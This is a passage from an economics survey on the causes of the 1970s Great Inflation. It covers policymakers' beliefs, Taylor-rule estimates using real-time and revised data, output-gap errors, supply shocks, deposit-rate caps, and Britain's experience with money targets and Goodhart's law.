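| 1972 | 3.8 in Federal Reserve staff figures; Burns suggested 4.5 | Possibly not at all |
| 1977 | 4.9, perhaps nearer 5.5 | Yes, but slowly |
| 1979 | About 6 | Much less than it used to |
| 1983 | Between 6 and 7 | Yes, with lost output and jobs |

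Policymakers did not move steadily towards the modern view. The Ford administration had returned to fairly conventional ideas by 1977, but a year later President Carter wrote that slow growth and high unemployment had a "very small" effect on the inflation he had inherited. That view would have led a government to tolerate too much demand without wanting any inflation. The usual story that policymakers knowingly accepted higher inflation therefore fails for the 1970s, when most of the inflation happened.

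### Blaming wages and neglecting money

Edward Nelson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argues in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (2004) that officials hardly connected inflation with monetary policy. He collected statements by politicians, officials and commentators from 22 American and 12 British newspapers and found three recurring beliefs: that interest rates and the money supply had little influence on total spending, that rising costs caused inflation, and that wage and price controls could hold it down. Officials who held the last two beliefs could rely on controls to contain inflation and use taxes and interest rates to create jobs.

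His best case is Britain, where policymakers did not use the Phillips curve to explain inflation in either the 1960s or the 1970s. Many thought that demand above full employment raised inflation but that slack did not lower it. In January 1971 a newspaper reported that Treasury officials were recommending a freeze on prices and incomes because squeezing demand would not work. That March the chancellor, Barber, declared that "the first priority must be to defeat cost inflation" while he loosened the budget and interest rates fell. A London newspaper argued that cheaper credit would itself slow price rises. In July 1975, with inflation at about 25 per cent, the Labour government ruled out any solution that relied on leaving workers and factories idle. Britain thus had much higher inflation than the United States even though its policymakers had not adopted the doctrine that supposedly caused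 American inflation.

American officials lost confidence during Nixon's presidency that they could control inflation. In 1970 Paul McCracken, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said that "inflations do respond to therapy". By 1974 John Dunlop, who ran the wage and price controls, was saying that "we just don't know how to control inflation". Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in September 1973 that nobody could responsibly blame that year's inflation on monetary management.

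The Ford administration's early 1976 projection is weaker evidence than Nelson thinks. It showed a return to full employment by 1980 with inflation falling by about three points. Nelson says this contradicts any kind of Phillips curve, because inflation should rise as unemployment falls. But in the worked example with expected inflation, inflation keeps falling as long as unemployment is above the natural rate, even as unemployment falls. If unemployment falls steadily from 8.5 per cent in 1975 to 4.5 per cent in 1980, and 4.5 per cent is the natural rate, the equation in that example implies that inflation falls by four points.

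Newspaper statements may not show what politicians believed, because politicians gain by blaming unions and oil producers whatever they privately think. But the minutes show that Burns took the same line in meetings whose records the public could not yet read. Nelson and the Romers disagree mainly about dates. The Romers see a return to orthodox views in the middle of the decade and a relapse in its last years, whereas Nelson thinks the return was slight and the relapse began in 1975. He accepts overestimates of potential output as a second cause.

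### Nixon's wishes and Burns's explanation

At Arthur Burns's swearing-in as Federal Reserve chairman, President Nixon called the audience's applause a vote of approval "in advance, for lower interest rates and more money". He said he respected Burns's independence but hoped that Burns "independently will conclude that my views are the right ones". DeLong thinks Nixon worried that he would lose re-election if growth was slow. He adds that nobody had a mandate to accept the economic harm needed to push inflation below 4 per cent, and that Burns might have ended the Federal Reserve Board as an institution if he had tried.

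Burns also influenced Nixon. The administration at first opposed formal limits on wages and prices, which Burns supported, but Burns prevailed. Nelson concludes that presidential pressure mattered most in 1970, when it probably made higher interest rates politically impossible. By 1971 Burns had his own reasons for easing credit.

Burns said in a lecture in Belgrade on 30 September 1979, *The Anguish of Central Banking*, that the Federal Reserve had had the power to stop the inflation at its start or at any later time. He said it had held back because it too was caught up in the "philosophic and political currents" that were changing American life. The public and Congress had come to expect government to secure jobs and incomes, and a central bank that tightened policy enough to end inflation would have defied them. Volcker announced his change of policy six days after the lecture.

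In June 1971 Burns told his committee he doubted that tight money would work, but in his Belgrade lecture he said that it would have worked and that politics had ruled it out. He may have changed his mind about the economics, or he may have preferred the explanation that made his judgement look better. The Romers would trust the minutes, because by the time of the lecture Burns knew how the decade had gone. But minutes record the reasons people gave to colleagues, and a chairman who was giving way to a president would be unlikely to tell them so.

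Records also cannot show which motive led to a decision when several motives favored it. In 1971 officials believed that the economy had a great deal of slack, they expected controls to deal with inflation, and the president wanted easy money before an election. Any one of these would have been reason enough to cut interest rates. Official explanations also changed with administrations. In 1975 Ford's Council of Economic Advisers traced the inflation since the mid-1960s mainly to monetary and fiscal policy, while Carter's Council in 1978 called higher fuel and food prices the dominant influence on the inflation of the early and mid-1970s. Historians can therefore use documents to rule out explanations more easily than to choose among those that remain. For example, it is very unlikely that Burns relied on a Phillips curve to trade higher inflation for more jobs, since he thought the old relation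 between unemployment and prices had broken down.

### The story economists told afterwards

In his 1976 Nobel lecture, Friedman described a profession that had foolishly accepted a lasting tradeoff between inflation and unemployment and therefore recommended inflation. Forder (2010), in *Friedman's Nobel Lecture and the Phillips Curve Myth*, replies that orthodox economists often rejected Phillips's analysis and that very few supported inflation on grounds open to Friedman's criticism.

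Lucas and Sargent made the story central to their case for a new kind of macroeconomics in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, which they presented in June 1978 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's conference "After the Phillips Curve". They argued that Keynesian predictions about inflation and unemployment had been "wildly incorrect" and that the doctrine behind them was fundamentally flawed. Solow, who was there, compared the economists' weapons to antique pop guns but warned that "the bullets are real" and that the Federal Reserve might soon fire them (quoted in Schwarzer).

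Lucas and Sargent's argument did not depend on what officials had believed. The simulations that Lucas criticised showed that the large models contained long-run tradeoffs between inflation and unemployment, which was a fault whether or not any government used the models to choose an inflation rate. But the stagflation of the 1970s made the argument persuasive. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) separates the advice on how to build models in Lucas's 1976 essay from its explanation of stagflation, and attributes much of the essay's success to the way it blended the two. Keynesian model builders answered the two separately. Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the best-known models, accepted that expectations mattered but wanted to study how people actually form them instead of assuming rational expectations. Klein, Blinder and Otto Eckstein mostly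 thought that changes in behaviour did not explain stagflation. By 1988 Blinder was calling the new school's victory a "triumph of conservative ideology over liberalism".

Lucas was more careful about the history than this charge suggests. *An Agenda without a Plan*, a study based partly on his private papers, quotes him in 1980 describing stagflation's legacy as a loss of confidence, "whether scientifically warranted or not", in the old framework for managing the economy. At a conference in October 1978, Stanley Fischer asked him to discuss what policy should have been in 1973–75. Lucas objected to the question because it presupposed that fine-tuning was desirable and feasible. He had also written that nobody could tell whether the long postwar expansion owed more to good luck or to good policy. By the same standard, the oil shocks make it hard to tell how much of the economic trouble of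 the 1970s came from bad policy rather than bad luck.

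## Statistical evidence on the causes of the 1970s inflation

Economists have also used statistics to estimate how much of the inflation was caused by officials' decisions, which cannot be learned from the officials' own statements. Most start with real interest rates, meaning the cost of borrowing after allowing for inflation, which were clearly low. Nelson calculates the American real rate for each year by subtracting inflation over the following quarter from the overnight rate. It was below zero in every year from 1973 to 1979 and reached 8.8 per cent in 1981. In Britain in 1975 the real rate was about minus 13 per cent. Economists disagree about why central banks let real rates fall so low, and about how much inflation there would have been even with higher rates.

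### How strongly central banks responded to inflation

An interest-rate rule describes a central bank's habits in one line:

*f* = *α* + *βπ* + *γy*

Here *f* is the overnight interest rate the bank aims for, *π* the inflation it expects and *y* the output gap, all in per cent. The gap is negative when the economy produces less than its potential. *β* and *γ* measure how strongly the bank responds to inflation and to the gap, and *α* is a constant. Most estimates also allow for the bank moving towards *f* gradually over several quarters. The best-known version comes from John Taylor, who had built the model of staggered wage contracts. In 1993 he showed that *α* = 1, *β* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.5 matched Federal Reserve policy from 1987 to 1992 well. With 2 per cent inflation and no gap, his rule gives an interest rate of 4 per cent.

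Subtracting expected inflation from both sides gives the real interest rate, which is what matters to people deciding whether to borrow and spend:

*f* − *π* = *α* + (*β* − 1)*π* + *γy*

If *β* is above 1, the real interest rate rises with expected inflation, which makes borrowing more expensive and slows spending. If *β* is below 1, the real rate falls as expected inflation rises, so the central bank adds to inflation even while raising its nominal rate.

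Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated the rule separately for the years before and after Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. They assumed officials' forecasts were right on average, so they could use the inflation that later occurred in place of the forecast. In their survey *The Science of Monetary Policy* (1999), they put *β* at 0.83 for 1960 to mid-1979 and 2.15 for mid-1979 to 1996. If expected inflation rises from 2 to 10 per cent with no output gap, the earlier rule raises the overnight rate by 6.6 points, so the real rate falls by 1.4 points. The later rule raises the overnight rate by 17 points.

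They also showed that when *β* is below 1, inflation can rise simply because people expect it to. The expectation lowers the real interest rate, which raises spending and prices. They suggested the 1973 oil shock as a possible trigger.

Nelson finds this implausible. British inflation had already reached 9.5 per cent in 1971, two years before the oil shock. Expectations that shift for no reason could as easily fall as rise, yet they would have had to rise in every country that had a great inflation. Such bursts of inflation should also die away, but investors behaved as if high inflation would last. The yield on British government bonds with no repayment date rose from 6.4 per cent in 1965 to 15.2 per cent in 1975.

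These objections count against self-fulfilling expectations as the cause, but a weak response would also have let ordinary shocks do more damage. The evidence of a weak response is strong for Britain. Nelson reports a *β* of 0.38 for 1970 to early 1979 with revised figures and 0.32 with figures available at the time, compared with 1.56 for the years since. For the United States, the result depends much more on which of the two sets of figures is used.

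### What officials could see at the time

Clarida and colleagues measured the output gap with data that included decades of later revisions. Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, re-estimated the rule with real-time data, the figures policymakers had when they made their decisions. He took expected inflation from the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared before each policy meeting from 1966 to 1995, and he based the output gap on the official estimates of potential output as they stood in each quarter.

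His estimate of *β*, the response to expected inflation, hardly changed, from 1.64 before Volcker to 1.80 afterwards. The response to the output gap, *γ*, fell from 0.57 to 0.27. On these figures, the Federal Reserve of the 1970s resisted the inflation it expected, but it also cut interest rates heavily whenever it thought the economy had slack.

Revised data obscure the Fed's strong response to forecast inflation because officials tended to forecast high inflation when they saw a lot of slack. Before Volcker, the correlation between their inflation forecasts and the output gap they perceived was −0.54. In the revised data it is about zero, since most of the slack turned out not to exist. Suppose forecast inflation rises by 4 points while the perceived gap falls by 6. Orphanides's earlier rule raises the interest rate by 6.6 points for the inflation and lowers it by 3.4 for the gap, a net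 rise of about 3.1. An economist whose data show no change in the gap would attribute the whole rise to inflation and estimate *β* at about 0.8. When Orphanides left the gap out of his equation, his estimate of *β* fell to 0.94.

Official estimates of the output gap in the 1970s contained large errors. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides 2000) compares the figures published at the time with those of 1999. The slack reported in 1969 was too large by about 2 per cent of output, and by 1975 the error had passed 10 per cent. Up to half of the 1975 error came from early figures that understated actual output. Most of the rest came from overestimating the growth of potential output, since an overestimate of one point a year makes the gap wrong by five points after five years. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers assumed that potential output was growing by 4.3 per cent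 a year, close to the 4.2 per cent by which actual output had grown from 1950 to 1969. From 1970 to 1998 output grew by only 2.8 per cent a year, because productivity growth had slowed. The Council lowered its assumption to 4 per cent in 1974 and reached 3 per cent only in 1979.

The Council's old assumption that normal unemployment was 4 per cent added to the error. Later estimates put the normal rate for 1970 at about 6 per cent, which by Okun's rule means the assumption made the estimated output gap about six percentage points too large.

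Orphanides applied Taylor's 1993 rule to the data available at the time and got interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set throughout the 1970s. With revised data, the same rule gives much higher rates. Following the rule would therefore have done little to prevent the inflation, even though economists had chosen it partly for its good performance.

### How a wrong gap becomes inflation

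Orphanides's formula for the effect of a lasting error needs only the rule itself. Let *r\** be the real interest rate that keeps the economy at its potential and *π\** the inflation the bank wants. If the bank measures the gap correctly, then in the long run the gap is zero and

*r\** + *π\** = *α* + *βπ\**

Now suppose the bank always believes that output is *x* per cent below its true position. The economy still ends up at its potential, but the bank sees a gap of −*x*, and inflation settles at some other rate *πx*:

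*r\** + *πx* = *α* + *βπx* − *γx*

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*πx* − *π\** = *γx* / (*β* − 1)

Before mid-1979 the average error was 4.9 points. A bank that responds with *γ* = 0.57 sets its interest rate 2.8 points too low. Inflation then rises until the bank's response to it has raised the real rate by the same amount. Each extra point of inflation raises the real rate by 0.64 points, so inflation must rise by about 4.4 points. A bank aiming for 2 per cent would therefore get more than 6 per cent. American consumer prices rose by an average of about 6 per cent a year from 1966 to 1979.

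The errors continued after Volcker became Fed chairman, averaging 3.6 points from mid-1979 to 1995. The table gives the extra inflation, in percentage points, that each rule would have produced with each period's errors.

| | Errors before mid-1979 (4.9 points) | Errors afterwards (3.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before mid-1979 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Rule afterwards | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement came from responding less to the gap, and only a little from measuring it better.

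The 4.4-point estimate is very imprecise because the formula divides by *β* − 1 and the standard error of *β* is 0.38. The extra inflation is 2.7 points if *β* is one standard error higher and nearly 11 if it is one standard error lower. The formula also describes where inflation would settle if the error were permanent, but the actual error grew until 1975 and then shrank.

A constant error would have produced high but steady inflation, but inflation in the 1970s also swung up and down. Orphanides attributes the swings to the timing of the errors. The Federal Reserve eased policy in the recession of 1970. According to revised data, output was back at its trend by early 1972 and the easing should have ended long before, but the figures available at the time still showed slack. Inflation rose rapidly, and in late 1973 the Federal Reserve raised the real rate to about 4 per cent in an economy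 that was already overstretched, which helped cause the next recession.

By the standards of many later models, the policy was reasonable. In a small earlier model by Orphanides, a central bank that cares equally about inflation and output and has perfect information should choose a ratio *γ*/(*β* − 1) of 0.84, close to the Federal Reserve's estimated pre-1979 ratio of 0.90. If the bank's data are as unreliable as those of the 1980s, it should choose 0.47. Using the perfect-information rule with such data makes inflation and output about 10 per cent more variable.

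Better methods would not have solved the problem, because estimating potential output means estimating a trend, and nobody can be sure where a trend is heading at its latest point. The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge how much AI has added to potential output so far. Orphanides and van Norden (2003), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, applied twelve methods to the data available in each quarter from 1969 to 1998. Later revisions to the estimated gap were often as large as the gap itself and frequently changed its sign. Many of the gap estimates seemed to help predict inflation when judged on revised data, but in real time, forecasts that ignored the gap were often more accurate.

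### Which figures, and which years

The version Orphanides published in 2004 lets the interest rate depend on its level in two earlier quarters instead of one, which makes very little difference to the results. In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) closely reproduced his estimates, with *β* at 1.63 and *γ* at 0.57, but disagreed with him about what they mean.

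One objection, which Taylor had raised earlier, is that the Council's estimates of potential output, and therefore of the gap, became politicised in the late 1960s and that serious analysts, including Burns at the Federal Reserve, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell therefore worked out what a well-informed economist could have believed about the gap at the time. They used research published in the 1970s, much of it in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, which had raised estimates of the natural rate of unemployment to about 5.2 per cent for 1971 and 5.5 per cent for 1975. They also fitted trends to the output figures then available. The table shows the estimated gap, in per cent of potential output, when unemployment peaked after the two recessions.

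| Estimate | Late 1971 | Mid-1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, at the time | −6.7 | −16.2 |
| Natural rate from research of the 1970s | −2.4 | −10.2 |
| Straight-line trend through data of the time | −2.2 | −10.8 |
| Congressional Budget Office, with hindsight | −1.3 | −5.0 |

Replacing the Council's gap for 1975 with the one based on published research raises the interest rate that Taylor's rule prescribes by three percentage points, which makes the Federal Reserve's actual rate look too low even by the standards of the time. But officials did not necessarily accept that research. The Federal Reserve's staff were still using a normal unemployment rate of 3.8 per cent in 1972, so the Council's gap is probably the better guide for the early 1970s. By 1975 the research was better known, and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell have the stronger case.

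They also object to the measure of inflation. When they replaced the staff's forecasts with the past year's inflation, as reported at the time, *β* was below 1 with every measure of the gap. The forecasts had been consistently too low during and after both recessions because the staff expected slack to reduce inflation faster than it did. A central bank can respond vigorously to its forecast and still let the real interest rate fall if inflation turns out higher than forecast. Orphanides's estimate is therefore better evidence of the Federal Reserve's intentions, while theirs is better evidence of how its policy affected the real cost of borrowing.

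Boivin (2005), in *Has US Monetary Policy Changed?*, suspected that treating all the years before Volcker as one regime was the problem. He also used the Fed staff's forecasts, but let the Fed's responses to inflation and unemployment change slightly each month, so each estimate depends mostly on data from around that date. The response to inflation was well above 1 in the early 1970s, fell sharply in 1973 and 1974, and was below 1 from 1975 to 1978. It recovered gradually, mostly between 1980 and 1982, rather than all at once in 1979. The response to unemployment weakened throughout the 1970s.

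The table compares the estimates for the years before Volcker's change of policy took hold.

| Estimate | Years | Inflation figure used | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarida and colleagues | 1960–79 | what inflation turned out to be | 0.83 |
| Orphanides | 1966–79 | staff forecast | 1.64 |
| Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, straight-line trend | 1969–79 | staff forecast | 1.32 |
| Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, straight-line trend | 1969–79 | inflation over the past year | 0.95 |
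| Boivin | 1969–79 | staff forecast | 1.37 |
| Boivin | 1974–79 | staff forecast | 0.83 |

Boivin's figure of 1.37 averages a strong response and a weak one, and moving the starting date changes the result. Ending his last sample one month earlier, in August 1979, lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.43. He put the probability that the response was below 1 at its weakest point at about 80 per cent, which is only suggestive. But the timing of the weakening fits what officials were saying, since Nelson dates to 1975 the return of the belief that slack hardly affects inflation. A weak response can hardly explain the inflation of 1973 and 1974, because that inflation came before most of the weakening.

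### Policymakers who learned from the wrong model

Estimates of a policy rule take officials' beliefs as given, but other economists built models in which officials revise their beliefs as data arrive. Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (2006) assumes that policymakers re-estimate the natural rate of unemployment and the behaviour of inflation each period and then choose the policy that looks best. High inflation can build up when they underestimate both the natural rate and the persistence of inflation, because they stimulate too much and then expect the resulting inflation to fade on its own. Once they see that it persists, they think bringing it down would destroy too many jobs, so they wait until the inflation is worse than the expected job losses.

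In *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2006), Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha model a central bank that makes a more basic mistake. It believes in a Phillips curve that omits expectations, although the true curve shifts with them. The bank keeps re-estimating its curve and changes its preferred inflation rate with each new estimate. In their account, shocks in the 1970s led the bank to see a tradeoff worth exploiting, and it stopped after later data changed its estimates.

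Both models reproduce the rise and fall of inflation. But the beliefs in them are estimated largely from the inflation they are meant to explain, so a good fit is weak evidence that anyone held those beliefs. The documents are a better test, and they support Primiceri's account. By 1970 officials had stopped talking of a lasting tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but they still underestimated normal unemployment.

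Nelson had already raised a statistical objection to an earlier model of Sargent's built on the same mistake. A central bank that deliberately chose higher inflation would still raise interest rates more than one for one whenever inflation exceeded its chosen rate, so an estimated *β* below 1 does not fit the model. The estimates with a *β* above 1 do not help this theory much either. If the normal real interest rate is 2 per cent, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell's reproduction of Orphanides's rule implies that the Federal Reserve was aiming for inflation of only 0.84 per cent.

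Inflation can also drift upward when officials make no mistakes about the economy. *The Great Inflation Drift* (Goodfriend and King, 2013) assumes that the central bank always knows potential output and understands there is no long-run tradeoff, and that everyone believes its policy. The bank's priorities are to keep output at potential and avoid sudden changes in interest rates. Suppose expected inflation is 2 per cent and the real rate that keeps output at potential is 3 per cent, so the overnight rate is 5 per cent. If productivity growth then slows unexpectedly and that real rate falls to 2 per cent, the bank can leave its interest rate at 5 per cent and keep output at potential only if expected inflation rises to 3 per cent. Nothing brings it back down afterwards, so a series of bad surprises pushes inflation steadily upward.

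Goodfriend and King blame the same slowdown in productivity as Orphanides does. They argue that the Federal Reserve could see the slowdown but cared too little about inflation, while Orphanides argues that it did not see the slowdown. The Council's assumption of 4.3 per cent growth in 1970 supports Orphanides, at least for the first half of the decade. Goodfriend and King's model may still explain why better information alone would not have been enough.

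### Oil, food and the end of price controls

Many economists blame much of the 1970s inflation on events outside the Federal Reserve's control. In the supply-shock explanation, large rises in food and energy prices caused the jumps in American inflation in 1973–74 and 1978–80, and the end of Nixon's price controls added to the first jump by letting firms make the increases they had been holding back.

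Supply shocks explain the shape of the jumps in inflation well. If fuel makes up 6 per cent of household spending and its price rises by half, that adds 3 points to inflation that year. If the price then stays at its new level, it adds nothing the next year, unless workers win higher wages to compensate. A supply shock should therefore produce a spike, and inflation did fall from 11.1 per cent in 1974 to 5.7 per cent in 1976.

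Blinder and Rudd (2013), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, redid the original calculations with revised data and newer statistical estimates, and found that neither did much to change the conclusion that supply shocks explain the inflation. They also rejected several versions of the claim that monetary policy caused the inflation spikes. Critics had pointed out that later oil shocks did far less damage, and Blinder and Rudd listed changes in the economy that might explain why.

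In *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s*, Barsky and Kilian (2000) presented a model in which monetary expansions and contractions produce most of the stagflation without any supply shock. They pointed out that the prices of other industrial raw materials surged before the oil price did in 1973–74, which strong world demand can explain but an Arab oil embargo cannot. They also argued that the same monetary swings helped raise the price of oil, so part of the supposed outside shock resulted from policy.

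Consumer prices include imported fuel, but the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of what a country produces, does not include imports directly. Barsky and Kilian found little independent evidence that the oil shocks raised the deflator, and showed that an oil shock could plausibly lower it. A rise in the price of oil can therefore increase the cost of living without causing general inflation in domestic prices.

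The growth of the money supply fits the monetary account. In Nelson's figures, growth in the broad American money supply rose from 3.9 per cent in 1970 to more than 12 per cent in both 1971 and 1972, and it exceeded 12 per cent again in 1976 and 1977. Both bursts came two to three years before a peak in inflation. However, these are only two episodes, and a commodity boom happened in both.

Later work tries to separate supply from demand within the oil market. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the usual method, which tracks oil production, world economic activity and the real price of oil together. The method assumes that production does not react to demand within the period, so it attributes any surprise in production to supply. Surprises in activity that production does not explain count as general demand, and any remaining surprise in the price counts as demand specific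 to oil, such as buying in fear of shortages. By this method, supply disruptions raise the price slightly and briefly, and demand was the main cause of the 1979 price increase.

These estimates weaken the simple explanation that a producer cut supply, but they do not establish that American monetary policy was responsible. They count stockpiling by buyers who feared the effects of the 1979 revolution in Iran as demand, although the Federal Reserve had nothing to do with those fears.

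Hetzel (2025) treats Volcker's success against inflation as proof that inflation is a monetary matter. That success did show that a determined central bank can stop an inflation, but it does not show that a central bank started the inflation of the 1970s.

### Savers' returns and drifting expectations

An interest-rate rule describes the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, but most households saved in bank deposits. A federal regulation, Regulation Q, capped the interest banks could pay on them. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl, in *The Financial Origins of the Rise and Fall of American Inflation* (2020), argue that the caps began to hold deposit rates down in the mid-1960s. As prices rose faster, savers' real returns fell, so households spent more and raised inflation further. Regulators loosened the caps from 1978, deposit rates jumped, and the spiral ended.

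Legal caps on bank deposit rates may have kept saving from becoming more attractive even if the Federal Reserve raised the overnight rate by more than inflation rose. The best evidence for this explanation compares places within the United States. Local inflation was higher where the caps held deposit rates down more. The comparison is useful because the oil price and the Federal Reserve's interest rate were the same everywhere. But it cannot show how much of the national inflation the caps caused, because that depends on effects that reached every place at once, which the comparison removes.

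In *Losing the Inflation Anchor* (2021), Ricardo Reis used surveys of expected inflation to argue that American expectations began to drift upward in the late 1960s, well before the oil shock, and that the spread of households' answers gave an earlier warning than the average did. Surveys are useful for dating the change and for testing the assumption in many models that everyone expects the same inflation rate. But people raise their expectations both when they lose faith in the central bank and when they pay more for petrol, so the date is weak evidence about the cause.

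### Which explanations fit together

The supply-shock and policy-error explanations are more compatible than the arguments between their supporters suggest. Inflation did not fall back to its earlier level between spikes. Its low points were 1.2 per cent in 1962, 3.3 per cent in 1972, under price controls, and 5.7 per cent in 1976. One-off price rises can explain the peaks but not why the low points rose, whereas persistent errors about the output gap would have raised them. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) treats the first oil shock as a supply disruption combined with easy monetary policy, and describes it as essentially the only postwar American precedent for the inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic.

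Errors in measuring the output gap do not fully explain the floor under inflation either. In 1969 the official gap was off by only about two percentage points. At Orphanides's ratio of 0.90, that error would eventually add 1.8 points to inflation, which had already reached 5.5 per cent. By then, the Vietnam War and the long delay in raising taxes had added to demand, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule includes neither.

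Other explanations conflict. The Federal Reserve cannot have raised interest rates both more and less than one for one with its own inflation forecasts in the same years. Boivin's estimates change over time, so both descriptions could be right at different dates. In that case, self-fulfilling inflation was possible only from about 1975, after the first peak. It is also hard to believe both that officials saw the productivity slowdown as it happened and that they overestimated potential output by several per cent.

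Policy may have mattered less than any of these accounts assume. According to Boivin, Sims and Zha attributed most of the difference between the periods before and after Volcker to the size of the shocks that hit the economy, not to a change in the Federal Reserve's behaviour. An estimated policy rule cannot settle this because people might have behaved differently under another rule, which is the point of the Lucas critique.

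The American record contains only one great disinflation. Between 1978 and the mid-1980s, the Federal Reserve responded more strongly to inflation and less to the output gap, official estimates of potential output became more realistic, regulators removed the caps on deposit rates, and the price of oil began to fall. Any of these changes could have lowered inflation, but they came too close together for national statistics to separate their effects.

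## What happened when policy regimes changed

Economists try to separate the effects of policy from those of oil prices and luck by comparing places and dates where the policy regime changed. From the mid-1970s many central banks tried to control the quantity of money. Around 1980 several used very high interest rates to force inflation down, and from 1990 a growing number announced an inflation target. None of these changes is a clean experiment, because governments tend to change regimes after something has gone wrong.

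### Money targets in Britain

A money target relies on stable velocity, which is the value of a year's output divided by the stock of money. If velocity stays at 3, a country with £100 billion of money spends £300 billion a year, and a central bank that holds money growth to 5 per cent also limits spending growth to 5 per cent.

In the 1960s, British holdings of money seemed to follow incomes and interest rates closely. Several studies found this pattern, including one that Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, co-wrote in 1970. In September 1971 the Bank stopped telling banks how much they could lend, and the banks ended their agreement on interest rates. The Bank expected to influence credit through interest rates instead. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, republished in 1984), Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

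Banks now competed for large deposits by paying higher interest. At times a company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another at a higher rate and keep the difference. The deposit counted as money although nobody had spent anything. The table shows the velocity of M3 (cash plus bank deposits), taken from a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1988), the official record of parliamentary debates.

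| 1963 | 1967 | 1971 | 1974 | 1977 | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 3.01 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.67 | 3.06 | 2.64 |

Velocity in Britain fell by a fifth in three years, then rose past its old level as spending and prices caught up with the money supply. Money growth surged in 1972 and 1973, about two years before inflation reached 24 per cent in 1975, so supporters of money targets could argue that money growth still led to inflation, only with a delay. Britain adopted a target for broad money in 1976.

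The fall in velocity in the 1980s was larger, and by 1986 it showed no sign of reversing. If the Bank of England had set a path for M3 in 1980 on the assumption of constant velocity, and kept to it, national spending in 1986 would have been 28 per cent lower than planned. The Bank's governor explained the fall in an October 1986 lecture, which the Bank published as *Financial change and broad money*. Under a scheme called the "corset", banks had been penalised if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The abolition of controls on moving money abroad in 1979 quickly made the scheme useless, and the government scrapped it in 1980. Banks then pushed into mortgage lending, and building societies (mutual lenders that had rationed mortgages) had to compete. Both paid more for deposits. Accounts that bore no interest or needed seven days' notice fell from 71 per cent of the big London banks'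 deposits in 1980 to 41 per cent in 1985.

Household debt rose from about 40 per cent of annual income to almost 70. A homeowner who borrows £10,000 against a house and leaves it on deposit adds £10,000 to the money stock without adding to spending. Companies and financial firms other than banks did much the same on a larger scale, and their deposits accounted for the whole fall in the velocity of £M3, the sterling money measure that Britain targeted.

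Britain met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, a broad measure of money, and one of those after the government had raised the range. Yet inflation had fallen from a peak above 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The governor of the Bank of England suggested in a lecture that it might be better to drop the broad target. The chancellor cited the lecture in his March 1987 budget speech (Hansard 1987) and kept a numerical range, 2 to 6 per cent, only for narrow money, which is mostly notes and coin.

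### Goodhart's law

The relation between money and incomes also broke down outside Britain. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country had tended to target the measure of money with the most stable past relation to incomes, and that by 1975 the breakdown seemed worst for the measures they had chosen. A governor of the Bank of Canada supposedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

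At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed what he called Goodhart's law, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and based it on only a limited set of observations. Others took it seriously and applied it in other social sciences, often in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

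Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, but the two describe failures with different causes. In Lucas's examples, people change their behaviour because their forecasts of policy change, as when a household hardly cuts its spending because it knows a tax is temporary. Banks and borrowers did not need to forecast policy to get around the corset. The authorities penalised one kind of deposit, so banks arranged credit in forms that the scheme did not count. Companies still borrowed and spent, but the measured quantity stopped tracking their spending.

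This difference affects the remedy. Lucas wanted governments to announce stable rules, because people's responses are easier to predict when they understand the rule. But when a government announces a penalty on certain deposits, banks learn which deposits to avoid. Goodhart also described a failure by the authorities themselves. They want to claim success in meeting a public target, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation. As a mild example, the British government raised its target range in 1982 and then met it.

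Some of what Goodhart noticed would have happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets. If a government picks the most stable of several relations, part of that stability is probably luck, and luck is unlikely to continue. But later evidence suggests that targeting also had an effect. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, cites a 1985 comparison of developed economies by Andersen, which found that in each country the targeted measure behaved differently from the other measures.

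Mark Taylor (not the John Taylor of the interest-rate rule) found less of a breakdown in Britain. In his *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, an equation for £M3 that begins in 1964 shows no break after the 1971 reform and forecasts 1981 to 1985 well. These results depend on including the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts. People's behaviour may therefore have been stable, given what banks were offering them. But the officials who set the targets in 1980 could not have included the rate on accounts that did not yet exist.

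### Money targets in the United States

American money targets failed for reasons that had less to do with control. In the mid-1970s, just as the Federal Reserve began to set ranges for money growth, the standard equations started to predict more money than people were holding, which economists called "the case of the missing money". In the early 1980s banks introduced new kinds of accounts, and the narrow measure, M1, became unpredictable again. The Federal Reserve gave up its M1 targets in 1987. It turned to the broader M2, but M2 grew so slowly in the early 1990s that a prominent model based on it would have forecast falling prices for 1991 and 1992, when consumer prices rose by 3 to 4 per cent a year.

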